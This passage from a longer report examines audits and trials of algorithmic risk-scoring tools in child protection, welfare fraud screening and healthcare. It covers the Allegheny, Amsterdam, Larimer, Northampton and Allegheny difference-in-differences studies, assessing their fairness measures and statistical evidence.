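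Auditors who have the model can test design choices directly. For the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), researchers from the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) obtained Allegheny County's records from 2010 to 2014, which had about 800 variables, and the screening tool's weights as of July 2021. According to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, the ACLU became involved after the US Department of Justice grew concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities.

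The auditors also examined the choice to show screeners only the highest score in a household. If someone reports concern about a 5-year-old who scores 5, and the child's older siblings score 10 and 18, the screener sees a high-risk notice for the whole family. When the auditors looked at children individually, similar percentages of Black and non-Black children had each score, except at the very bottom and top of the scale. Under the household rule, the tool would label 33% of Black households and 20% of other households as high risk. Household size didn't explain the gap. Larger households have more chances of a high score, but Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size.

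The household rule also affects how accurate the tool appears. The tool's developers had mostly reported how well it predicted removal for individual children. When the auditors evaluated the household scores that screeners use, the AUC was sometimes lower, and false positive rates and racial gaps were sometimes larger.

The auditors then removed some of the county's data and retrained the model. "Ever-in" variables permanently record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation, or eligible for certain public benefits.

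| Records removed | Households with such records | AUC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.739 | |
| Juvenile probation | 27% of Black households, 9% of others | 0.737 | The tool labelled over 10% fewer of the affected families as high risk |
| All "ever-in" variables | Jail: 65% and 40%. Benefits: 97% and 80% | 0.737 | In households of five or more, the racial gap in recommended investigations fell from 17.4 to 15.6 points |

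Most of the racial gap in large households therefore remained without the "ever-in" variables. The ACLU audit makes a stronger case that these variables were unnecessary. If two models are almost equally accurate and one of them raises a family's risk score because of an old jail record, choosing between them is a policy decision, though the developers treated such choices as technical. In a 2017 report, they called one threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". However, the AUC averages over all possible pairs of children, so a small change in it could hide a larger change in accuracy among the high scores that trigger an investigation by default.

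Mental health and addiction records raise a similar problem. The auditors found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used the county's behavioural health services. Those with this record scored up to three points higher, enough to lift a child from 15 to the high-risk cutoff of 18. Parents who pay for private therapy have no such record. Retraining without the behavioural health data again changed the AUC by less than 0.01.

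The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. The county had earlier defended the tool as "more accurate" and "inherently more transparent" than its existing decision-making. The audit doesn't settle that comparison, since it examined only the tool's scores. The auditors also didn't claim to measure whether the tool was fair. They pointed out that the outcome it predicts, a child's removal, is partly a result of the tool.

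### A correction that failed in live use

Amsterdam audited its welfare model throughout development and also measured the bias of the caseworkers the model was meant to replace. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Officials wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share justified. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 variables that excluded gender, nationality and age.

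The main outside analysis is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave this investigative newsroom the model, but European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' individual records. According to the newsroom's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

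Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness measures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

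The first three measures suggest that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones in the city's data were labelled as worth investigating, so the measures had to conflict. The labels came from past caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were subjective.

The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, because officials need to check only the applications that the model flags. For the false positive rate in the third row, they would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

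In 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

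The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. Among applications that had not deserved it, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city told the public in the *Researchworthiness* entry of its Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

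The correction made some disparities worse, which the city's chosen measure did not capture. Among flagged applicants, the gap widened between the shares of Dutch and non-Dutch people who were wrongly flagged. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap widened too. The city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

In 2023 Amsterdam used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

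The extra investigations probably occurred because the cutoff was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city could have raised the cutoff. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but the weights corrected for patterns in old investigations, and new applicants may have differed from the people in those files.

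Chance may also have contributed to the reversal. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people in both groups, the same relative difference would just reach statistical significance.

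In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found an algorithm with so much bias "very difficult to justify". Members of the team had wanted to test it for about another year. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that stopping was itself "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city could not say which option was fairer. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during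 the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article, however, says a human reviewed the same applications.

### What happens after the score

Obermeyer and colleagues used hospital records to examine which patients doctors enrolled, as well as the tool's scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3%, so doctors had corrected little of the bias. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

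Even these records did not show which patients benefited from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and the audit's measure of fairness relies on the same assumption. If some very ill patients gain little from extra appointments, enrolling more of them would distribute places more equally without making patients' health more equal. The Allegheny audit covered less of the process, because it is impossible to tell from a score whether the screener followed it or whether the investigation helped the child.

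An audit that finds no problem needs as much scrutiny as one that does. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on artificial medical data in which they had planted disparities. One step looks for variables that stand in for a patient's group. It correctly diagnosed all 144 test cases when given the right list of suspect variables, but when given a wrong list it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and gave no warning.

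### Who sets the objective

Auditors can miss a deeper problem if they take the tool's purpose for granted. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit begun after an institution has chosen the objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest its decisions.

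The health score supports their argument. An auditor who accepted cost as the objective would have found almost equal costs at each score and passed the software. But the case also shows that an audit of past records can expose a bad objective if the auditors have a separate measure of what matters. Obermeyer and colleagues had one because hospitals record diagnoses and blood tests separately from bills. Child protection agencies seldom have a separate measure of harm.

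Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, about the tool. Officials dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's comments. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that equal error rates would not have resolved.

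Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Someone wrongly flagged by such a tool might get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated. Hilde Weerts suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026) that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

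Institutions that commission an audit can also keep its results from the public. Eticas delivered its report on the Latin American alert system in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the main findings six years later without naming the country, so outsiders cannot check them against the full report. Such a check would be useful because Eticas had publicly warned before the audit that the system would act as a poverty detector, and then reported that scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell.

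By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas's 2021 audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian tool that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. The audit found that the tool underestimates risk most often for younger women. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade. They do not know whether officials adopted any of their recommendations for the childhood alert system, but they assume it is still scoring children.

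## The randomised trial of a child protection tool in Colorado

Audits of past records can compare scores with needs, but they cannot show whether children fare better when workers see the scores. Larimer County, Colorado, tested this by randomly choosing which families' scores its workers could see. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reported that when workers could see the scores, children had fewer injuries, gaps in harm between groups shrank, and workers investigated fewer low-risk Black children. The paper's February 2026 revision still reports a small average reduction in harm, with a p-value just under the usual significance threshold, but the trial no longer gives firm evidence that the tool narrowed the gaps in harm.

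### How the trial worked

Hotline workers in the county pass most reports to a team that meets the next weekday morning. About six people, led by a supervisor, hear the allegation read aloud, look up the family's history and talk until they agree. They investigate about 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally. Some of the families they don't investigate get a voluntary visit or other light help, and many never learn that anyone reported them.

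The Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool and trained it on about 500,000 records from across Colorado, each covering one child in one report between 2010 and 2014. Like Allegheny County's tool, the Colorado tool scores each child from 1 to 20 by the predicted risk of removal within two years. A score of 20 means a 48% chance of removal, a score of 15 means 14%, and a score of 1 means less than 0.5%. The model relies mostly on the household's past contact with child protection. It uses neither race nor the allegation in the new report, so the team always has important information that the score does not reflect.

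The trial ran for 17 months, from November 2020 to March 2022. The first time a household came up, software randomly assigned the mother to the tool group or the control group and gave her children the same status. It assigned mothers rather than households because separated and recombined families often overlap. Children kept their status if someone reported them again, which mattered because the average child appeared in about two reports. The same teams handled both groups on the same mornings, but the screen showed no score for control families.

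The final sample has 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of cases where they could see one. Grimon and Mills compare everyone in the tool group with everyone in the control group, so they measure the effect of making the tool available, whether or not staff use it (the intention-to-treat effect).

Until March 2021, an error in the assignment software overwrote some children's status, and the researchers dropped 238 of these children. Fixing the error caused two more problems. When a household contained children from both groups, the software moved them all to the tool group, which took 80 children out of the control group. It also began assigning siblings with no recorded mother separately. If any of them was assigned to the tool group, the team saw scores for all of them, so three such siblings had only a one in eight chance of staying in the control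 group. The researchers adjust for the number of siblings in these families.

### How the harm index is built

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records because investigations and removals partly reflect the agency's own behaviour. They left out the first 30 days after assignment because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for existing problems.

The 2026 version counts six kinds of hospital visit for each child:

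- high-priority visits (emergency, urgent or trauma)
- visits for an injury
- emergency visits that ordinary care could have prevented, such as some for asthma
- visits involving exposure to drugs or other substances
- visits where a doctor recorded maltreatment
- visits for an intentional injury, from assault or self-harm

To combine them, the researchers put each count on a common scale. For child *i* and kind of visit *k*:

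z(i,k) = (child's count − control group's average count) / control group's standard deviation

They average the six values for each child and rescale the result into an index with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the control group. A lower index is better.

This method gives rare events a lot of weight. In the data for the January 2025 version, control children averaged 0.66 high-priority visits but only 0.013 visits with a maltreatment code. If the standard deviations were 1.5 and 0.12, one extra high-priority visit would raise its component by 0.7, and one extra visit with a maltreatment code would raise its component by 8.3. A single visit can also count several times. If a child arrives at the emergency department with a burn and the doctor records an assault, three components go up.

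Values on the index are therefore very uneven. In the 2025 data, the worst 1% of values were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean, so a few children can greatly change the average of a small group.

Hospital visits are also only a proxy for harm. A child who goes hungry or lives in fear may never see a doctor, and a visit depends partly on whether a parent seeks care. Randomisation makes such differences about equal between the tool and control groups, but it does not remove them between rich and poor families or between ethnic groups. If low-income parents use emergency departments because they have no regular doctor, the index will overstate the harm to their children relative to others. The hospital score that used cost as a proxy for illness had the same kind of flaw.

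### Average harm fell, but the estimate is imprecise

The table gives the main results from the 2026 version. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one reported if the tool had no effect. The last row's interval and p-value are calculated from the published standard error.

| Outcome | Effect of making the tool available | 90% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
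| Harm index | −0.050 standard deviations | −0.091 to −0.009 | 0.046 |
| Injury visits per child | −0.034 (down 21%) | −0.065 to −0.003 | 0.068 |
| Harm-related visits per child, counting each visit once | −0.074 | −0.149 to 0.000 | 0.100 |
| Harm index using only whether a child had any visit of each kind | −0.038 standard deviations | −0.091 to 0.015 | 0.24 |

Children who entered foster care scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, so the average effect is about a tenth of that difference. The interval for the reduction in injuries runs from about 2% to about 40%.

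The last two rows matter because they depend less on how the index weights visits. Both estimates point towards less harm, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The tool had almost no effect on whether a child went to hospital at all (41% of children in the control group did). If the benefit is real, it came mainly from fewer repeated or severe episodes.

The worst cases fit that interpretation. Grimon and Mills report that access to the tool prevented two thirds of the cases in the top 1% of the index. The top 1% of 4,681 children is about 47, which would mean roughly 33 in the control group and 14 in the somewhat larger tool group. The difference is large, but it is based on few children.

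The researchers base their estimate of the tool's value on those few children. They treat the drop of about 20 children at the extreme as 20 prevented cases of maltreatment and assume that each prevented case saves the government at least $62,500, or at least $1.25 million in all. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. The researchers acknowledge that many of these children may already have been victims, but a quarter of the estimated savings would still cover the cost.

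Several checks support the main result. The tool had no detectable effect on cancer visits or on lower-priority visits, where an effect would have suggested that families had changed how they used hospitals. Harm also did not fall in the 11% of tool cases where workers looked for a score but could not find it. However, the result is sensitive to assumptions about the children whose status changed during the trial. Under the extreme assumption that none of them suffered harm, the estimated effect would shrink to −0.041 (p = 0.101).

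The share of children reported again fell by 1.8 percentage points (standard error 2.0) and removals rose by 0.3 points (standard error 0.7), but neither change was clearly different from zero.

### What the revision changed

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the main hospital analysis | 3,431, reported in the first year | All 4,681 |
| Components of the harm index | 5 | 6, with substance exposure added |
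| Effect on the harm index | −0.061 (p below 0.05) | −0.050 (p = 0.046) |
| Effect on injury visits | Down 29% (p below 0.05) | Down 21% (p = 0.068) |
| Joint test that the tool changed gaps in harm | p below 0.001 | Earlier result was a software error |

The researchers used only the first year because hospital records ended in June 2022, which left little time for injuries to appear among children who joined the trial late. The county also began showing scores for control families once the trial ended. But the researchers had not committed to that choice in advance, and the estimates shrank when they included everyone.

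Economists register their trial plans so that readers can tell which analyses were planned first. The AEA RCT Registry (2022), run by the American Economic Association, keeps this trial's original plan, from August 2020, alongside the later changes. The original plan listed eight kinds of hospital or insurance claim, including those for broken bones, injuries and vaccinations, and seven time periods, which made 56 possible comparisons. Each compared the share of reports followed by such a claim. In September 2022, six months after the trial ended, the researchers added the number of visits, substance exposure and several other measures. They wrote that they had just seen the codebooks and were preparing to receive the hospital records.

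If so, they could not have chosen the new measures by looking at the results, but they still had many choices to make afterwards. The primary outcomes listed in the AEA RCT Registry include no combined harm index, and Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they had not specified how to combine the hospital measures. They tried other ways of combining them, including different weights, and most gave p-values close to 0.05. The version closest to the shares in the original plan, which records only whether each kind of visit happened, gave the weaker result in the last row of the earlier table.

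The registered design also included groups that would see an explanation of the score, either alone or beside the number. The county asked for a simpler trial, so the effect of explanations was not tested. The researchers also changed how they calculated standard errors, grouping children by household instead of by team and day, which suits the design because the software assigned households.

### Did gaps in harm between groups shrink?

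Without the tool, the harm index was higher for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children whose families received food stamps (SNAP). The estimates suggest that access to the tool cut each of these gaps by roughly 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Comparison | Gap without the tool (standard error) | Estimated change in the gap | p-value |
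|---|---|---|---|
| Black children and others | 0.38 (0.38) | −62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children and others | 0.18 (0.10) | −82% | 0.16 |
| Girls and boys | 0.092 (0.041) | −80% | 0.10 |
| SNAP recipients and others | 0.11 (0.040) | −55% | 0.17 |

The gap for Black children is itself uncertain. The trial included only 170 of them, 3.6% of the sample, and the earlier calculation of sample sizes shows that a trial with so few can reveal little about a change in disparity. If they were split between the groups in the same proportion as the other children, about 76 were in the control group. One child with an index of 29, the highest value in the 2025 data, would raise the average of those 76 by 0.38, which is the entire estimated gap. This would also exaggerate the tool's benefit, because the change in disparity is the gap with the tool minus the gap without it.

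In the 2025 version, the researchers supplemented the weak individual results with a joint test of all four gaps. It gave a p-value below 0.001, and they described the cumulative evidence for a reduction as strong. In a footnote to the 2026 version, they explain that a software error had produced that p-value. The revised estimates give little support for such a low value. Combining their four p-values would give a joint p-value of about 0.14 if the changes were independent, which they are not, since a Hispanic girl from a low-income family counts in three of the comparisons.

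Grimon and Mills now also offer a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (a statement of how likely each possible effect was before the trial) and updates it with the data. Their prior for each gap is uniform, so every change from −200% (the gap reverses and is just as large) to +200% (the gap triples) is equally likely.

A uniform prior this wide adds almost no information, so the most likely value after the update is the original estimate, and the 90% interval is close to the ordinary confidence interval. The analysis mainly restates the same uncertainty as a probability. The prior is also hard to defend as a belief about the tool, because it gives a 75% chance that showing workers a number changes the gap by more than half.

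A more sceptical reader might expect a change near zero and be about 95% sure that it is smaller than half the gap in either direction. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 25% expresses this belief. If the trial's estimate is *b*, with standard error *s*, the expected change becomes:

b × 25² / (25² + s²)

The factor is small when the estimate is imprecise. Applying both priors to the published estimates, and ignoring for simplicity the uncertainty in the original gaps, gives these results:

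| Comparison | Chance that the gap narrowed, uniform prior | Chance that the gap narrowed, sceptical prior | Expected narrowing, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children and others | 70% | 56% | 3% |
| Hispanic children and others | 92% | 71% | 13% |
| Girls and boys | 95% | 77% | 17% |
| SNAP recipients and others | 91% | 76% | 15% |

Under either prior, the trial makes it more likely that the gaps shrank than grew. It supports a claim that they halved only if a reader already thought such large changes quite likely. The researchers had not registered the most favourable comparison, which was between girls and boys.

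### Fewer investigations of low-scoring Black children

The trial's other equity result concerns surveillance. The overall rate of investigations did not change, but investigations appear to have become much less common for Black children with scores below the median. The approximate rates below come from the 2026 regression estimates.

| Children investigated | Without the tool | With the tool |
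|---|---|---|
| Black, score below the median | 69% | 32% |
| Other, score below the median | 27% | 30% |
| Black, score above the median | 43% | 41% |
| Other, score above the median | 32% | 31% |

Among low-scoring children, the gap fell from 43 percentage points to 2. The paper's text gives the initial gap as 60 points, which does not match its regression table. Grimon and Mills also randomly shuffled the tool and control labels many times to see how often chance alone produced a change this large, which gave a p-value of 0.03.

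The groups are small, though, and the smallest has only 23 children. In a group of that size, a fall from 69% to 32% means that 7 children are investigated instead of 16. A team makes one decision for a whole household, and the average report named more than two children, so there were even fewer separate decisions.

The control group's figures also look odd, because workers without the tool investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than high-scoring ones. Bias against Black families would not by itself explain that difference. The model's score does not reflect the current allegation, so the low-scoring Black children in the control group may by chance have included several with alarming reports. In that case, the gap would have been smaller in the tool group even if nobody had looked at the scores.

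Other versions of the analysis give weaker results. The estimated reduction was not statistically significant under the registered plan, which used the full 20-point scale instead of dividing children at the median. It was also not significant when the researchers added information on race from hospital records. Across Black children of all scores, the gap fell from 20 points to 7, but the standard error of the change was 11 points.

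Child protection records did not state the race of 1,360 children, eight times the number recorded as Black. The main analysis counted these children as white. Leaving them out made little difference to the estimated fall, but counting them all as Black reduced it to 8 points. It is extreme to assume that all of them were Black, or that none were, as the main analysis did.

Harm among low-scoring Black children was similar with and without the tool, but the researchers say the sample was too small to rule out an increase.

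### Better decisions without following the score

Workers with the tool did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The link between scores and investigations was weak in the control group and barely changed when workers could see the scores. Yet the children seem to have been harmed less. Grimon and Mills argue that the score helped workers understand everything else they knew about a family.

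They describe this with a simple model. A worker combines a general belief about a group's risk, α, with a noisy impression of the particular child, m:

Estimated risk = (1 − γ) × α + γ × m

The weight γ is the share of the variation in workers' impressions that reflects real differences in risk. Suppose a worker believes that a group's average risk is 40 on some scale, and their impression of a child from that group is 10. With γ at 0.5, the worker estimates a risk of 25. If the score makes the impression more reliable and γ rises to 0.8, the estimate falls to 16 because the worker relies less on the stereotype and more on their impression of the child. The model also predicts larger benefits for groups whose members differ more in risk, provided the tool reduces noise equally for each group.

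The main test compares children in the tool and control groups whose reports the teams closed. The two groups should have started with the same mix of risks, so if children with closed reports turned out safer in the tool group, the workers there must have been better at choosing which reports to close. In the 2025 data, the harm index for these children was 0.074 lower in the tool group than in the control group, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. The test is imperfect because another report could lead to a later investigation, but the estimate was similar when the researchers excluded children whom the county later investigated.

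A second test used investigators' findings. Investigators recorded injuries on 6% of the children teams referred without the tool and about 11% of those referred with it. They did not receive the scores, so the researchers attribute the difference to which families the teams chose to investigate. Investigated children in the tool group also had histories that predicted more future harm.

In the 2026 results, among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average when teams did not have the tool and 0.1 above when they did (p = 0.070). Teams with the tool still closed some of the highest-scoring reports, but these were apparently the safer ones.

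The teams' notes point to a possible explanation. Using the tool raised the share of discussions that mentioned siblings or custody from 59% to 63%, and the share that mentioned urgency, past events or new circumstances from 65% to 69%. The score summarises the family's history, so it may have freed workers to ask what was new in the current report. But these are small changes in counts of words such as "last" and "current", and they are better evidence that the conversations changed than of why children were safer.

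The explanation also requires investigations to be quite effective. About 30% of children were investigated with or without the tool, so an average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations across all children means that each investigation must have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm, on average, than before. That is a third of the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not. Better choices about whom to investigate could have achieved this if they reached a few children in serious danger. The trial did not measure the effect of an investigation directly, and part of the average improvement may be due to chance.

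### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

If people who saw the score but did not follow it made better decisions, they might have done even better by following it. Larimer County could not test this because state law requires investigations of some allegations and prohibits them for others, whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best result an algorithm could have achieved if it had selected the 30% of control children with the highest scores for investigation.

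Take 100 children and suppose the team and the algorithm would each investigate 30, but agree on only 12.

| | Algorithm investigates | Algorithm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | 12 children: outcome known | 18 children: assume no extra harm without an investigation |
| Team did not | 18 children: subtract an assumed benefit, R | 52 children: outcome known |

For the 18 children whom only the algorithm would select for investigation, the researchers subtract R from the harm index, but never below the value for a child with no harmful visits. For the 18 whom only the team investigated, they keep the observed outcome. The estimate for the algorithm therefore includes the benefit of 48 investigations, although the algorithm would select only 30 children.

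Even with this advantage, the algorithm alone did slightly worse than the teams with the tool for any R below one standard deviation, which is already a very large benefit. The difference was well within the range of chance, so the comparison does not establish that people with the tool do better than the algorithm alone. It also gives no reason to hand the decisions over to the algorithm.

Calculating which children the algorithm alone would have selected for investigation is easier, because it requires no guess about outcomes. The algorithm would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the tool. The estimated gaps in investigations by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all smallest when people made the decisions with the tool, although some of the differences were imprecise.

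The researchers also considered a rule like Allegheny County's, which makes investigation the default at high scores. In the control group, such a rule might have led to investigations of badly harmed children with scores of 20. Once teams could see the scores, the children in the high-scoring cases they closed were no more harmed than the average control child, so requiring more investigations would probably have made little difference.

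The model in these comparisons had no information about the current allegation. Grimon and Mills think this limit may have helped the teams, because workers knew what they were expected to contribute. It also made the algorithm poorly suited to making decisions alone, and a model that could process the hotline report might do better.

### Other counties and other trials

Larimer County's population is 92% white, and its median household income is about 15% above the national average. Its child protection workers decide on reports in groups, which Grimon and Mills suspect helped, although they could not compare group decisions with individual ones. A county where one screener handles a report alone, or where half the reported children are Black, could have different results for both safety and equity.

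Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated a similar tool in a separate trial in Douglas County, Colorado, but it offers little help, partly because it was too small to detect moderate effects reliably. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial assigned the tool to a team for a day, so every family the team discussed that day was in the same group. A family that was reported again could be in the other group the next time. With equal odds each time, half of the families reported twice would have been in both groups, which makes it hard to learn how the tool affects children over months. Grimon and Mills say their own study adds to that trial by analysing equity and using hospital records.

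*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a newer trial in Northampton County that is closer in size to Larimer's, with 4,752 reports over 14 months. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer attention, and unlike the teams in Larimer, they responded to the score itself. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Later reports are another proxy outcome, and placing a child in foster care may reduce them simply because the child is no longer at home.

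The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. This is more modest than the result first reported from Larimer, where the tool seemed to reduce disparities. How well each placement was chosen also matters more for equity when a tool leads to more removals, because a mistaken removal harms a family much more than an unnecessary visit.

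## Child protection with and without a tool: studies without randomisation

Most agencies switch a tool on for every family at once, as Allegheny County did in August 2016, so there is no control group like the one in the Colorado trial. Researchers have to use earlier decisions, or decisions the tool could not affect, to estimate what staff would have done without it. Their results depend on assumptions that a randomised trial would not need.

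### Fewer investigations of Black families in Allegheny County

If investigations become rarer after an agency adopts a tool, the cause could be the tool, a new law or a shortage of staff. A difference-in-differences study tries to remove causes that affect everyone by comparing the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Rittenhouse and colleagues did this with neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They compared reports involving at least one Black child with reports involving white children and no Black children:

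Change in the gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

Before screeners had the tool, they were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, the investigation rate fell by about 4.0 points for Black children's reports and 0.7 points for white children's. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Among reports with similar allegations, sources, children's ages and risk scores, the gap started at 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1.

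The calculation assumes parallel trends, that is, that without the tool both rates would have changed by the same amount. If the gap had already been closing by a point a year, it would have been smaller after 2016 even if every screener had ignored the scores. Researchers usually check this assumption by plotting the gap over time. In Allegheny County, the quarterly gap is noisy but shows no consistent trend before the tool. The yearly gap drops sharply in 2016 and then widens again. However, screeners had no tool for the first seven months of 2016, and the gap was unusually small in the quarter before the launch, so some of that year's drop may predate the tool.

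The pattern across scores is better evidence that the tool played a part. Among reports scoring 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2 and stayed lower. Investigation is usually the default at these scores, and it became more common, which gave screeners less discretion to treat families differently. A general change in the county could have produced the same pattern only if it mainly affected the highest-scoring reports.

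The unwarranted disparity also shrank, but most of it remained. Rittenhouse and colleagues could estimate it only as a range, which fell from 8.8–10.5 points before the tool to 6.2–7.2 points afterwards.

### Fewer removals, compared with a control group

Reports that allege abuse can serve as a control group for removals but not for screening decisions. The law requires the county to investigate every such report, so there is no screening decision to compare, but a child may be removed from home whether or not the report alleges abuse. If removals of Black children had become rarer throughout the system, they should also have become rarer in cases that began with an abuse report.

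The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of reports followed by a removal within three months, calculated from the study's simplest regression for 2015 to 2019.

| | Black children's reports | White children's reports | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect reports (screeners use the tool) | −1.4 | +0.5 | −1.9 |
| Abuse reports (investigation required by law) | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
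| Difference | −1.7 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

After adjusting for the details of the reports, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed the gap in removals by 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a narrowing of 3.5 points to a widening of 0.1.

The control group helps only if, without the tool, the racial gap would have changed by the same amount in abuse and neglect cases, and these cases differ greatly. Almost two thirds of the abuse reports alleged physical maltreatment, compared with 9% of the neglect reports. About 21% of neglect reports mentioned a caregiver's substance abuse, compared with 4% of abuse reports. If the county had changed how it treated parents who use drugs, the change would hardly show in the abuse reports. The researchers adjust for whether a report mentions drugs or alcohol,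 but that does not account for a change in how investigators respond to the same problem.

The estimate also looks too large for the proposed mechanism. Investigators never see the score, so the tool should affect removals only by changing which families they visit. Investigations of Black children's reports fell by about 4 points. For this to reduce removals by 1.7 points, about 40% of the investigations that no longer took place would have had to end in a removal, but only 9% of investigated neglect reports did. Screeners may also have swapped some reports for others, which the totals would not show. But the tool steers them towards families at high risk of removal, so most swaps should have increased removals. An effect of a few tenths of a point would be easier to explain, and the interval includes effects that small.

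### Counting mistakes by later removals

A smaller gap could still leave children worse off if screeners closed reports about children in danger. To check for this, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a false negative when screeners closed a report and a child entered foster care within six months. They defined false positives in two ways. The table shows each kind of mistake as a share of all neglect reports, whereas the earlier examples used shares of harmed or unharmed children.

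| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative: closed, then a child entered foster care | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| False positive: investigated, but no child entered foster care | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| False positive: investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every rate fell, and the researchers conclude that the tool improved decisions for both groups. False positives rose among the abuse reports over the same period, so a general increase in removals or confirmed allegations does not explain the improvement. But among the highest-scoring neglect reports, investigations that led to no foster care became more common, as expected when investigation is the default.

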